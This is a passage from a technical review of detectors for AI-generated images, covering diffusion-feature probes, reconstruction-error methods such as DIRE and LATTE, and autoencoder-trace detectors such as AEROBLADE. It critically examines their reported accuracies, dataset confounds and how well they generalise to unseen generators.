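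The formula in the 2026 paper is therefore a measure of similarity, yet Bonechi and colleagues read larger values as greater distance. They most likely subtracted the result from 1 and left this step out of the formula. The group's first paper, *Diff-Props* (Bonechi, Andreini and colleagues, 2024), supports this explanation. It calls the measure "correlation distance", and for the 16 × 16 down-sampling layers on Pascal VOC, the average rises from 0.42 for two objects of the same class in the same photograph to 0.81 for objects of different classes in different photographs. If these numbers were similarities, two dogs in one photograph would be less alike than a dog and a boat in different photographs. The 2026 paper's conclusions therefore probably stand, but anyone who applied its printed formula would reach the opposite ones.

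The pairs fall into three groups: two real objects, two generated objects, or one of each. If a layer separates real from generated, the mixed pairs should be farther apart than pairs in either of the other groups. With 26 million pairs, even a trivial difference would be statistically significant, so Bonechi and colleagues report two measures of the size of the difference. Epsilon-squared (ε²) ranks all the distances together and gives the share of the variation in rank that depends on a pair's group. Cliff's delta (δ) compares two groups. It is the probability that a random distance from one group is larger than a random distance from the other, minus the probability that it is smaller.

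The table shows six of the 15 layers, with the average distance in each group and the accuracy of a linear probe.

| Layer | Two generated | Two real | One of each | ε² | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down-sampling, 64 × 64, first | 0.497 | 0.432 | 0.478 | 0.012 | 87.21% |
| Down-sampling, 16 × 16, second | 0.849 | 0.868 | 0.899 | 0.037 | 97.50% |
| Up-sampling, 16 × 16, first | 0.659 | 0.693 | 0.764 | 0.115 | 97.41% |
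| Up-sampling, 16 × 16, third | 0.832 | 0.838 | 0.830 | 0.005 | 98.05% |
| Up-sampling, 32 × 32, first | 0.798 | 0.794 | 0.860 | 0.053 | 98.33% |
| Up-sampling, 64 × 64, first | 0.318 | 0.295 | 0.240 | 0.099 | 96.39% |

The first 16 × 16 up-sampling layer has the largest effect. Its δ is 0.42 between mixed and generated pairs and 0.30 between mixed and real pairs, so a random mixed pair is farther apart than a random generated pair about 71% of the time and farther apart than a random real pair about 65% of the time. The groups still overlap a great deal. Some of the overlap is unavoidable because the subject also affects the distance, and 26 million is about the number of pairs one gets by comparing every object with every other, including cats with trains.

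Effect size alone is misleading for the first 64 × 64 up-sampling layer. Its ε² of 0.099 is the second highest of all, but its mixed pairs are the closest together, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. The paper's table of effect sizes gives δ without its sign, so the reversal is visible only in the table of averages.

### Linear probes

Next, Bonechi and colleagues trained a linear probe on each layer to classify objects as real or generated. They assigned 85% of the images to training and 15% to testing before extracting the vectors, so objects from the same image could not appear in both sets. Such overlap would have made the test too easy.

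Every layer except the first two in the network reached an accuracy above 94%, and the first 32 × 32 up-sampling layer did best, at 98.33%. Joining its vector to the one from the first 16 × 16 up-sampling layer, which had done best on the distance measure, gave 2,560 numbers per object and raised accuracy to 99.26% (balanced accuracy 99.13%).

Distances and probes give different results for the layers because they use the features differently. The third 16 × 16 up-sampling layer has almost the same average distance for all three groups, yet a probe on it reaches 98.05%. If 20 of a layer's 1,280 channels differed reliably between real and generated objects while the rest varied with the subject, those 20 would hardly change the distance between two whole vectors, but a probe could give them large weights and largely ignore the others.

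The best layers appear to differ by only a few test objects, though this is inferred from an estimate of the test set's size. If the 26 million pairs are all the possible pairs, there are about 7,200 objects, and the 15% used for testing is about 1,080. Nearly all the reported accuracies correspond to a whole number of errors out of 1,079, which supports this estimate. An accuracy of 99.26% would then mean about eight errors, and 98.33% about eighteen. By the usual formula for a proportion, eight errors in 1,080 are compatible with a true accuracy from about 98.5% to 99.6%. The range should be somewhat wider because several objects can come from one image. The data were also split only into training and test sets, leaving no separate images for choosing the best layers. The finding that a probe separates the two groups almost perfectly still holds, but the evidence for which of the top layers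 is best is weaker.

To check that the result wasn't due to a small, hand-picked sample, Bonechi and colleagues collected 32,000 more images, 16,000 of them photographs and 4,000 from each of the four generators, and didn't check the outlines by hand. Accuracy was 98.68% with the filters for class and size, and 97.00% without them. Small objects caused most of the drop, since the size filter alone brought accuracy back to 98.27%. An object that fills 1% of the picture covers only two or three positions on a 16 × 16 grid, so its average is based on very little data.

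A larger sample makes a lucky result unlikely, but it doesn't remove differences between the sources, because the new images come from the same sources as the old ones. *GenImage* generated its pictures with the template "photo of" followed by one of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, which tends to produce a single subject, whereas COCO photographs often show several. ImageNet's labels also include over a hundred dog breeds and very few kinds of people, while people are the most common subject in COCO. Every source uses the same seven classes, but the mix of classes may differ, and diffusion features contain a lot of information about subject and setting. A probe could lower its error rate by treating dogs as slightly more likely to be generated. That alone couldn't produce 99% accuracy, but it could contribute to it.

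### Whole images and edited regions

The outlines are another possible source of error. The photographs came with them, but a network drew those of the generated images, and a probe might pick up any difference at the edges. Bonechi and colleagues repeated the experiment without outlines by averaging each layer over the whole image. Accuracy was 98.85%, which would be about seven errors in some 600 test images, so the separation does not depend on the outlines. Without outlines, Stable Diffusion's features scored 1.3 points higher than those of CLIP, a general-purpose encoder.

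Object vectors are still useful when only part of an image is fake. MagicBrush is a collection of real photographs altered according to written instructions, with masks showing the altered areas. Bonechi and colleagues used about 8,800 of its images, extracting vectors from the altered objects and from the untouched areas. A linear probe distinguished the two sets of vectors with 97.65% accuracy.

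This is in some ways the study's best-controlled experiment, because the real and generated regions are in the same picture and the same file. But the altered region is usually a single object, while the rest of the image is mostly background, so a probe might learn to recognise objects instead of edits. Applying the same mask to the original photograph, which MagicBrush includes, would have tested this. If the probe also flagged the unedited object, its accuracy would be weak evidence that it detects edits. MagicBrush also contains series of successive edits, so a random split of the images could put versions of the same photograph in both the training and test sets, making the test easier.

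### Naming the generator

The same features can also show which generator made an object. For each generator, Bonechi and colleagues trained a probe to pick out its objects from all the others, including the real ones.

| Generator to identify | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 68.86% | 84.06% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 69.57% | 84.99% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 together | 98.45% | 98.70% |
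| Midjourney | 96.22% | 98.05% |
| DALL-E 3 | 98.85% | 98.98% |

The results for the two Stable Diffusion versions show why balanced accuracy matters. The probe's accuracy of 84.06% is lower than the roughly 86% that a classifier would reach by always answering "no", because only about 14% of the images come from version 1.4. The balanced accuracy of 68.86% is more informative. If version 1.4 has the same share of the objects as of the images, the two figures together imply that the probe found slightly less than half of the version 1.4 objects and wrongly attributed about a tenth of all the others to that version.

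When Bonechi and colleagues treated the two versions as one generator, balanced accuracy rose to 98.45%. So the features identify Stable Diffusion very well but can't separate its versions. This is expected, because the versions share the decoder that turns latents into images, and GenImage describes the same training settings for both except for the number of fine-tuning steps (225,000 for version 1.4 and 595,000 for version 1.5). The similarity also shows up with an ordinary image classifier. In GenImage's tests, a network trained to detect images from version 1.4 scored 99.7% on images from version 1.5.

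Bonechi and colleagues suggest that such features could serve as a fingerprint of the tool that made an image. They also found that DALL-E 3's objects were far from both the photographs and the other generators' objects, which they attribute to its recognisable style. DALL-E 3's cat stands out in a figure comparing cats from each source. The way researchers collected the images may also contribute to this difference. In *ImagiNet*, Boychev and Cholakov (2024) took most of their DALL-E 3 images from a public collection by the dataset publisher LAION and filed them as "uncategorized" instead of as photos. Some of those images may not have been meant to look like photographs, so separating them from COCO pictures may partly mean recognising illustrations.

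That matters for anyone who hopes to use these distances to measure realism. In this study, nobody rated how convincing or attractive the images were, and no experiment compares a probe's output with human opinion. A DALL-E 3 cat might lie far from the photographs because it looks artificial, or because its prompts asked for a particular look. A Stable Diffusion cat might lie nearer despite an obvious error such as a fifth leg. The experiments can't show whether the features respond to any of these differences.

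### Generators missing from the training set

In practice a detector will be used on images from generators that its developers never saw. Bonechi and colleagues therefore trained classifiers on real objects plus the objects of one generator, counting the two Stable Diffusion versions as one generator, and tested them on the others. They tried the linear probe and k-nearest neighbours, which learns no weights. It finds the training objects whose vectors are closest to the new object's vector and gives the new object the label that most of them have.

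Each cell gives the accuracy of the linear probe, followed by that of nearest neighbours.

| Trained on | Tested on Midjourney | Tested on Stable Diffusion | Tested on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 98.0% / 90.9% | 54.3% / 88.5% | 66.4% / 80.6% |
| Stable Diffusion | 53.0% / 87.7% | 98.9% / 91.9% | 52.7% / 78.3% |
| DALL-E 3 | 65.8% / 84.2% | 54.1% / 77.1% | 99.1% / 90.7% |

The linear probe is nearly perfect on the generator it was trained on but scores between 53% and 66% on the others. Nearest neighbours score lower on the training generator, at about 91%, but reach 77% to 88% on the others.

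The tables don't make clear whether the test set includes real objects, which affects what an accuracy of 53% means. If the set has equal numbers of real and generated objects, 53% is close to guessing. If it has only generated ones, the probe found about half of them. Earlier work makes the first reading plausible. Ojha, Li and Lee (2023), in *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, tested a classifier trained on images from ProGAN, an older GAN, against images from a latent diffusion model. It labelled 99.61% of the real images correctly but only 3.05% of the generated ones, for an average of 51.33%. They concluded that the classifier had learned to recognise ProGAN's particular traces, and that "real" had become a "sink class" for any image without them. GenImage's ordinary classifier failed in much the same way, dropping from 99.9% on Stable Diffusion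 1.4 to 54.9% on Midjourney, and using diffusion features does not protect a linear probe from this problem.

When Bonechi and colleagues trained one probe on all four generators together, it reached 99.26%, so a single flat boundary in the features separates these photographs from the output of all four. Training a probe on just one generator doesn't lead to that boundary.

A simplified example shows how both results can hold. Suppose one feature is 1 for Stable Diffusion objects and 0 for everything else, and another is 1 for DALL-E 3 objects and 0 for everything else. The sum of the two separates real objects from both generators' objects perfectly. But a probe trained only on photographs and Stable Diffusion objects would put all its weight on the first feature and classify every DALL-E 3 object as real. A probe trained on both generators would combine two unrelated features, which would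 not help detect objects from a third generator. With 2,560 features and only a few thousand training objects, a probe could easily learn a boundary of this kind.

Nearest neighbours would also fail in this example, because a DALL-E 3 object would be closer to the photographs (distance 1) than to the Stable Diffusion objects (distance 1.41). In the actual study, nearest neighbours succeeded most of the time, so objects from different generators must share something in these features that the photographs lack.

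That common property may not be a sign of generation. Under nearest neighbours, transfer was best between Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, at about 88%, and both sets came from GenImage, where they were made with the same prompt template. Transfer was weakest between DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion, at 77% to 78%, and the DALL-E 3 images came from another collection with other prompts. File formats may also differ, since the benchmark files used in *Déjà VAE* (2026) were JPEGs for real images and PNGs for generated ones. Neighbours could be similar because of their composition, file format or origin, and the cross-generator tables don't show which.

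The two methods also give different results for which generators are most alike. The linear probe transferred best between Midjourney and DALL-E 3 (about 66% in both directions), while transfer to or from Stable Diffusion was close to 50%. With nearest neighbours, Midjourney was closest to Stable Diffusion. This may be because the probe relies on a few very reliable traces specific to each generator, while the distance between whole vectors depends more on the picture's overall appearance, but the study doesn't test this.

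Ojha and colleagues had already found that nearest neighbours on frozen CLIP features transferred well. They argued that a feature space never trained to separate real from fake is less likely to favour the traces of one generator. A linear probe on the same features transferred almost as well, beating the earlier detector by 23 points on unseen generators, compared with 26 for nearest neighbours. The wide gap between the two methods in Bonechi and colleagues' results is therefore not a general weakness of linear probes on frozen features. It may come from Stable Diffusion's features or from the small training sets, whereas Ojha and colleagues trained on 720,000 images.

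A probe can also fail on new generators even though its features have a boundary that works across generators. Cai, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, studied Perception Encoder, a network trained to match images with captions. They trained a linear probe on its features using images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 only, and it averaged 84.8% on nine sets of images resembling those found online. They then changed only the probe's training, starting from the network's encodings of the phrases "AI generated" and "a real photo" instead of random weights and using a lower learning rate. The average rose to 92.9%. Without any training, the two phrases scored 86.5%, better than the probe that started from random weights.

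The features already contained the information, but training on one generator had failed to bring it out. The same could be true of Stable Diffusion 1.5, but the remedy wouldn't transfer directly, because a denoiser's activations don't share a space with encoded text. A more direct test would be to train a probe on three generators and test it on the fourth, using photographs that match the generated images in subject and file format. If its accuracy on the fourth generator approached that of the pooled probe, that would be good evidence of a shared boundary.

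Bonechi and colleagues caution that the separation may depend on "generator-specific artifacts or dataset-specific correlations", and that they have not established a general boundary between real and generated images across all generators. They interpret the performance of nearest neighbours as a sign that some local structure transfers, but only partly. They leave compressed and otherwise processed images, deliberate attempts to fool the classifier, and newer generators such as SDXL and Flux to future work.

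## Following an image's latent through several denoising steps

Bonechi and colleagues classified images by the activations inside a denoiser. Other detectors add noise to an image, let a diffusion model remove it, and measure how closely the result matches the original. Their developers expect the model to rebuild generated images more faithfully than photographs, because photographs contain details that the model would not have produced.

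### From errors in pixels to errors in latents

The first detector of this kind was DIRE (diffusion reconstruction error), which Wang, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *DIRE for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, built on a diffusion model that works directly on pixels. They run the model backwards. At each step the network predicts the noise in the image, and the program adds that noise instead of removing it, until only noise is left. This procedure, called DDIM inversion, involves no randomness, so generating from the resulting noise should give back roughly the original image x. The error is the absolute difference at every pixel:

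DIRE(x) = |x − R(I(x))|

Here I is the inversion and R is the regeneration, each done in 20 steps. An ordinary image classifier then learns to distinguish the error maps of photographs from those of generated images.

Wang and colleagues trained this classifier on photographs of bedrooms and on bedrooms generated by ADM, a diffusion model from 2021. Its average accuracy on bedrooms from eight diffusion models was 99.9%, compared with 86.5% for a classifier trained on the images themselves. DIRE also classified 99.9% of the bedroom images correctly in a test with StyleGAN, a GAN. The original idea doesn't explain this result, since it doesn't account for why a diffusion model would be good at rebuilding a GAN's images. DIRE did much worse in later tests, such as GenImage, where it averages only 72.7% after training on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

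DIRE is also slow, taking more than two seconds per image in tests by Luo, Du and colleagues (2024), in *LaRE2*. They also point out that errors build up over the many steps, so a poor copy may be the fault of the procedure and not a sign of a photograph. Their measure, LaRE, takes a single step in latent space. They encode the image into a latent z_0, add noise ε at step 200, and run the denoiser of Stable Diffusion 1.5 once:

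LaRE = average of (ε − ε_θ(z_t, t))² over four samples of ε

Latent reconstruction error (LaRE) is the denoiser's training loss, computed separately for each position in the latent. It is about eight times faster to extract than DIRE. Luo and colleagues compared 1,000 photographs with 1,000 generated images and found that the loss was consistently higher for the photographs, with the clearest gap between steps 100 and 500.

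The error is also higher wherever an image has fine detail, so a photograph of a clear sky could easily have a lower error than a generated forest. Luo and colleagues therefore use the error to decide which regions and channels of an ordinary image encoder's features should count most. With training on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and testing on all eight GenImage generators, average accuracy was 66.2% using the error alone, 73.1% using the image alone, 76.8% when the two were simply joined, and 84.5% with the full method.

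*FakeInversion* (Cazenavette, Sud and colleagues, 2024) returns to full inversion but keeps more of what it produces. A captioning model describes the image, and Stable Diffusion, prompted with that caption, turns the image into noise and then back into an image. The classifier receives the original image, the recovered noise and the rebuilt copy. Cazenavette and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, these three are enough to estimate how probable the image is under Stable Diffusion. They assume that diffusion models make similar mistakes about which images are probable, so this estimate should also help detect images from other generators.

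They also built a harder test. For each generated image, they used reverse image search to find a similar real one on a web page from before 2021, so a detector couldn't succeed by recognising subjects or styles. They retrained the detector of Ojha and colleagues on Stable Diffusion images and set its threshold to catch 80% of DALL-E 3 images. It then wrongly flagged 36% of randomly chosen web images and 80% of the matched ones.

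On the matched sets, FakeInversion, trained on Stable Diffusion images, had an AUROC of 0.759 for DALL-E 3, 0.807 for Google's Imagen and 0.664 for Midjourney. On eleven open generators, it averaged 0.63 with only the image as input, 0.64 with only the rebuilding error, and 0.77 with all three inputs. The rebuilding error, which DIRE relies on, was therefore about as useful here as the image alone. The released version of DIRE averaged 0.493, which Cazenavette and colleagues blame on a fault in the published weights.

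### How LATTE works

LaRE uses one noise level, and the other two detectors keep only the end points of a long process. Some researchers suspected that the steps in between are informative too. According to *FIRE* (2024), whose own contribution is to find the frequency bands of an image that are hardest to rebuild, a method called SeDID had already computed errors at several steps. Vasilcoiu, Najdenkoska and colleagues (2025), in *LATTE*, follow the latents themselves. Their detector, whose name is short for latent trajectory embedding, works as follows:

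1. Encode the image into a latent z_0 with the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1.
2. Add noise to z_0 with the usual formula, separately for steps 981, 741, 521, 261 and 1. This gives five noisy latents z_t.
3. Run the denoiser once on each, and subtract some of the noise it predicts: ẑ_t = z_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε_θ(z_t, t)
4. Pass the image through ConvNeXt, a general-purpose image encoder, to get one feature vector per patch and one for the whole image.
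5. Combine each of the five latents with the patch vectors by cross-attention, which lets a latent draw on the patches most relevant to it.
6. Average the five results, join the average to the whole-image vector, and classify the result with a single linear layer.

Training adjusts ConvNeXt as well as the new layers, while the diffusion model stays fixed.

The formula in step 3 uses the single-step α_t instead of the cumulative ᾱ_t, so it doesn't estimate the clean latent. On Stable Diffusion's usual schedule, √(1 − α_t) never exceeds about 0.11. At step 981, where the latent is almost pure noise, the formula therefore removes only about a tenth of that noise. At step 1, the result is almost identical to the original latent.

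The word "trajectory" is also slightly misleading. In real generation, each latent is computed from the one before it. LATTE instead starts all five from the clean latent, which avoids hundreds of denoising steps but makes them separate measurements rather than successive points on one path.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar generators

Vasilcoiu and colleagues trained LATTE on the Stable Diffusion 1.4 part of GenImage and tested it on all eight generators. The table compares its accuracy (%) with DIRE, LaRE and AIDE, a 2025 detector that combines statistics of small patches with features of the whole image.

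| Generator | DIRE | LaRE | AIDE | LATTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 99.7 | 100 | 99.7 | 100 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Wukong | 99.4 | 100 | 98.7 | 98.9 |
| GLIDE | 58.1 | 88.5 | 91.8 | 95.8 |
| BigGAN | 49.8 | 68.7 | 66.9 | 89.8 |
| Midjourney | 65.8 | 74.0 | 79.4 | 88.8 |
| VQDM | 54.3 | 97.2 | 80.3 | 80.8 |
| ADM | 54.5 | 61.7 | 78.5 | 74.0 |
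| Average | 72.7 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 91.0 |

All four detectors are nearly perfect on both versions of Stable Diffusion and on Wukong, so their averages differ mainly because of the other five generators. LATTE's biggest advantage is on BigGAN, the only GAN tested. It is weakest on ADM, where AIDE does better, and on VQDM, where LaRE leads by 16 points.

LATTE's lead over AIDE is less convincing than it looks, because the result seems unstable. When Vasilcoiu and colleagues trained LATTE on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 instead of 1.4, its average accuracy fell from 91.0% to 83.9%, just below LaRE's 84.5%, and its accuracy on BigGAN fell from 89.8% to 61.7%. The two versions of Stable Diffusion are almost the same generator, and Bonechi and colleagues' probes could barely tell their images apart. Such a small change in the training data shouldn't matter much, yet it moved the average by 7.1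 points, more than the 4.1-point lead over AIDE. The paper reports no repeated training runs, so we can't tell how much of the drop is due to chance. Averaged over all eight choices of training generator, LATTE scored 82.6%, LaRE 79.1% and DIRE 67.2%. This is better evidence that LATTE improves on the earlier methods, though its lead over LaRE is modest.

Chameleon, a collection of generated images chosen to look convincing, is much harder. LATTE reached 63.8% accuracy after training on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 68.3% after training on all of GenImage. AIDE reached 62.6% and 65.8%. A detector that made almost no errors on familiar generators still misjudged about a third of these images.

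LATTE did better on DIRE's own collection, again after training only on Stable Diffusion 1.4. It averaged 85.7% on bedrooms, 93.9% on ImageNet subjects and 91.1% on faces, ahead of LaRE and AIDE on all three. Its bedroom results ranged from 63.3% on the diffusion model DDPM to 99.9% on the text-to-image model IF.

Vasilcoiu and colleagues also compressed, cropped and blurred the test images and added noise to them. LATTE kept more of its accuracy than LaRE under all four treatments, but the researchers acknowledge that heavy JPEG compression and strong blur still weaken it. It also tends to misclassify photographs as generated when they have smooth textures, saturated colours or stylised lighting, so it may be responding partly to how an image looks. Nobody rated the images for realism, so the results don't show whether LATTE's errors resemble those of human viewers.

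### What the latents add

LATTE contains a large image encoder that could classify images without a diffusion model. Vasilcoiu and colleagues therefore trained versions with parts removed, all on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Inputs | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Five latents only | 53.2% |
| Image encoder only | 74.9% |
| Both, without cross-attention | 85.7% |
| Both, with cross-attention | 91.0% |

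The latents add 10.8 points when they are simply joined to the encoder's features, and 16.1 points in the full design. The gain is about 40 points on GLIDE and BigGAN, 22 on ADM and VQDM, and 5 on Midjourney. The encoder alone already scores 99.9% on images from Stable Diffusion, so there is almost no room to improve.

On their own, though, the latents are almost useless, reaching only 58.3% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the generator in the training set. In Bonechi and colleagues' study, a linear probe on the denoiser's activations exceeded 98% on the same generator. The datasets differ, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the wide gap suggests that most of the readable information is in the activations rather than the denoiser's output. The output is only a prediction of noise, and three or four of LATTE's five latents are still mostly the random noise that the researchers added.

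It is therefore surprising that the latents help the encoder so much. They may carry a weak signal that is only useful when the network also has information about what is in the picture. Luo and colleagues saw the same pattern with LaRE, whose error map was a poor detector but worked well for guiding the image features. Alternatively, the extra layers or the added noise may keep the encoder from relying too heavily on traces of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Training the full network with the five latents replaced by random numbers, or by five copies of the clean latent, would separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't include that test.

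Vasilcoiu and colleagues also varied the number of latents:

| Latents | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 13 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 83.6% | 85.0% | 91.0% | 89.9% | 84.6% | 84.0% |

A single latent from step 521 provides more than half of the improvement over the encoder alone. Five latents do much better, but fifteen do hardly better than one. Vasilcoiu and colleagues attribute the decline to redundancy, though redundant latents ought to be harmless if the network can ignore them. Results seem to vary by several points between training runs, so part of the peak at five could be luck. These figures come from the same eight generators as the headline result, so if the choice of five steps was based on them, the 91.0% is somewhat too high.

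The order of the steps is useful for classification. Vasilcoiu and colleagues tried a version in which the five latents exchange information through self-attention before classification. It scored 82.4% without information about which step each latent came from, and 89.6% with it. Plain averaging without this information scored slightly higher, at 91.0%, but that version has separate cross-attention layers for each step, so it can also treat early and late steps differently.

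The researchers averaged the size of the change between neighbouring latents over many images and found that photographs changed smoothly and evenly from one noise level to the next. They had expected generated images to change smoothly and photographs to show small inconsistencies. Images from GLIDE needed much larger corrections, and those from Midjourney and BigGAN changed abruptly between the first two steps. ADM's images changed in almost the same way as photographs, which fits the low accuracy on that generator. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, the changes were concentrated in the centre of the picture.

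Vasilcoiu and colleagues attribute the last pattern to the denoiser's tendency to concentrate on the centre of the image, where objects usually are. GenImage's prompts each describe a photo of a single thing, so the pattern may instead reflect how its generated images are composed. The classifier can use any consistent difference, whatever its direction or cause, so LATTE's accuracy is not evidence that diffusion models reconstruct generated images more faithfully.

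### Newer versions of the rebuilding idea

As generators improve, the rebuilding error may become a weaker signal. *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images* (Qi, Ye and colleagues, 2026) explains why with a simple model. In this model, rebuilding an image moves it to the nearest image the diffusion model could have generated, then adds a random error. A generated image does not have to move, so its error is only the random part. A photograph's error also includes the distance it moved. This distance is large and easy to detect when the generator is weak, but with a strong generator it is small and the random error hides it.

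Their solution is to rebuild the image twice. If x′ is the copy of x and x″ is the copy of x′, they compute

Δ² = |x − x′| − |x′ − x″|

Suppose the random error in one pixel's brightness is 5 units, and a photograph's pixel is also 1 unit away from anything the model would generate. The first error is 5 for a generated image and 4 or 6 for the photograph, depending on the direction of the random error. If the random error varies by several units from image to image, a difference of 1 is too small to detect. But the first copy of either image is itself a generated image, so the second error contains only the random error, 5. Subtracting the second error from the first leaves 0 for the generated image and 1 or −1 for the photograph.

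This works only if the random error is nearly the same both times, as the argument assumes. The argument also assumes that the generated image comes from the model that rebuilds it. In their experiments, however, Qi and colleagues rebuilt every image with ADM, though many of the test images came from newer generators such as SDXL and Kandinsky 3. ADM might rebuild those images no better than photographs.

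The method uses one classifier trained on the first error and another trained on Δ², and accepts an image as real only if both classifiers do. With 40,000 photographs and 40,000 ADM images for training, it was about as accurate as DIRE (99.41% against 99.37%). With a quarter of the data, it reached 94.55% against DIRE's 92.96% when the generated training images came from Kandinsky 3, and 96.42% against 94.83% when they came from SDXL. The gain is about 1.6 points in both cases. The paper reports it as 20% to 30%, which is the share of DIRE's errors that the method removes. The method takes 2.46 seconds per image, compared with 1.35 for DIRE.

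The photographs in these experiments were JPEG files and the generated images were PNG files. Qi and colleagues retrained the detector on Kandinsky 3 using only PNG files, and its accuracy on images from five text-to-image generators was 94.09%, compared with 100% for the original version. On moderately compressed JPEG copies of the same test images, its accuracy was 83.15%. They conclude that the detector doesn't depend on the file format. The drop from 100% suggests that the original version did to some extent, though the retrained one kept most of the accuracy.

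*AEROBLADE* (2024) goes further in avoiding the computation needed for rebuilding by skipping the denoiser and using only the autoencoder. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Low, High, and Semantic-Level Vision-Language Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection*, list two main weaknesses of detectors based on rebuilding: they need a lot of computation, and their accuracy depends on which model does the rebuilding, so they may fail on images from unknown generators.

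Ameen and Islam (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Images via Diffusion Snap-Back Reconstruction*, rebuild each image with Stable Diffusion 1.5 at four strengths, 0.15, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.90. The strength sets how much noise the program adds before removing it. They measure each copy's similarity to the original in three standard ways, then add three numbers that summarise how the similarity changes with strength, such as the first strength at which one measure falls below 0.80. They give these 15 numbers to a logistic regression, a linear classifier, instead of training a large classifier.

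On 4,000 images, half of them generated, the AUROC was 0.993. Generated images changed gradually as the strength rose, while photographs changed sharply at high strengths. LATTE's designers expected this pattern but didn't find it. One likely reason for the disagreement is that every generated image in this dataset came from Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was also used to rebuild the images. Ameen and Islam also compared finished copies with the originals, whereas the LATTE analysis compared partly denoised latents with each other.

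The high score may not carry over to other images. The AUROC was only 0.824 on an undefined "clean subset" of the data. The tests with compression, blur and other damage used just 24 images, and the AUROC was only 0.833 even on the undamaged ones. Ameen and Islam acknowledge that they tested only one diffusion model and leave others to future work.

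## Traces left by the image decoder

DIRE, LATTE and the other detectors in the previous section run an image through a denoiser. In the last step of a latent diffusion model, a decoder turns the finished latent into pixels. This leaves a trace in every image the model generates, and researchers can find it without a denoiser.

### Why a second pass changes little

An autoencoder with encoder E and decoder D reconstructs an image x as R(x) = D(E(x)). Stable Diffusion's latent is much smaller than the image, so its decoder can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible images. A photograph is almost never one of them, so reconstruction changes it into a similar image that the decoder can produce. An image generated by Stable Diffusion is already an output of the decoder, so reconstruction hardly changes it. It is close to a fixed point of R, an input that R leaves unchanged.

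Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, explain why a photograph loses fine detail when an autoencoder encodes and decodes it. They treat the photograph as a scene plus random noise from the camera's sensor. The noise is unpredictable and the latent is small, so the latent keeps the scene and drops most of the noise. If the decoder is trained to minimise squared error, its best output is the average of all the images that share a latent, and the noise cancels out in that average. Real autoencoders are also trained with other objectives, so the argument isn't a strict proof for them, but Nebioglu and colleagues found the same loss of detail in the autoencoders of Stable Diffusion 1.4, SDXL and FLUX.1.

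*AEDR* (2025) uses two passes to work out whether an image came from a particular autoencoder. It measures the mean squared error of each pass and divides the first by the second:

t = L(R(x), x) / L(R(R(x)), R(x))

For an image from that autoencoder, both passes make similar small changes and t is near 1. Any other image changes more in the first pass, which moves it into the decoder's range, than in the second, which starts from an image already in that range. If the two errors are 0.004 and 0.001, t is 4. *DNA* (2026) uses the same ratio to decide which family of generators made an image. The ratio method resembles the double rebuilding of Qi and colleagues, who subtract one error from the other, but the ratio method needs only the autoencoder.

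### Detection without training

Jonas Ricker, Denis Lukovnikov and Asja Fischer used the effect to build *AEROBLADE*, a detector that requires no training. It computes the distance between x and R(x), and a small distance suggests that the image is generated. The distance is LPIPS, which compares an image classifier's activations for the two images and roughly follows human judgments of similarity. Since the generator isn't known in advance, the method computes the distance with three autoencoders (those of Stable Diffusion 1, Stable Diffusion 2 and Kandinsky 2.1, another text-to-image model) and keeps the smallest.

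Ricker and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 real images and 1,000 images from each of seven generators. The mean average precision was 0.992, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. With the threshold set to flag 5% of real images, the method caught at least 96% of the images from every generator. But its performance depended on using the right autoencoder. For Stable Diffusion 1.1, average precision was 0.992 with its own autoencoder and 0.716 with Stable Diffusion 2's. Midjourney's autoencoder isn't public, but Stable Diffusion 2's gave the smallest distance for over 99% of Midjourney's images, so the two autoencoders are probably similar.

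They also tried adding denoising steps to the reconstruction, as DIRE does. One or two steps made almost no difference, and more steps made detection worse. For this method, at least, the denoiser added errors but no useful information.

The distance depends on the picture as well as its origin. A photograph of a plain wall is easy to rebuild, and so is a blurred photograph, because it has already lost the detail that the autoencoder would remove. In later tests for *Déjà VAE*, AEROBLADE flagged 48% of slightly blurred photographs as generated. Ordinary processing also makes generated images harder to detect. When Rajan, Ojha and colleagues (2024) randomly compressed, resized, blurred and recoloured their test images in *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images*, AEROBLADE's detection rate for Stable Diffusion fell from 74.5% to 28.1%.

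### Training on photographs and their copies

Rajan and colleagues used the same trace to train a classifier called AlignedForensics. They passed 179,257 photographs through the autoencoder of an early latent diffusion model and trained a network to tell the photographs from the resulting copies. A photograph and its copy have the same subject, composition and size, so the network can't use these to tell them apart.

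The classifier trained on copies of photographs detected 99.5% of images from Playground, whose denoiser is three times as large as that of the early model. A detector with the same design, trained on fully generated images, detected 82.1%. After random processing, the figures fell to 76.4% and 24.3%. Some photographs came from WebP files, and their copies did not fully inherit the marks of that compression, so the classifier trained on copies learned to treat those marks as a sign of a real image. It also detected only 25.9% of images from FLUX.1, whose latents have 16 channels instead of four.

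In one experiment, Rajan and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish 100,000 abstract patterns drawn by short graphics programs from copies of those patterns reconstructed by Stable Diffusion 1.5's autoencoder. The classifier detected between 98% and 100% of unprocessed images from each of six groups of generators, but it also misclassified about 15% of real images as generated. Its training set contained no photographs, so it can't have learned what makes a picture look like one.

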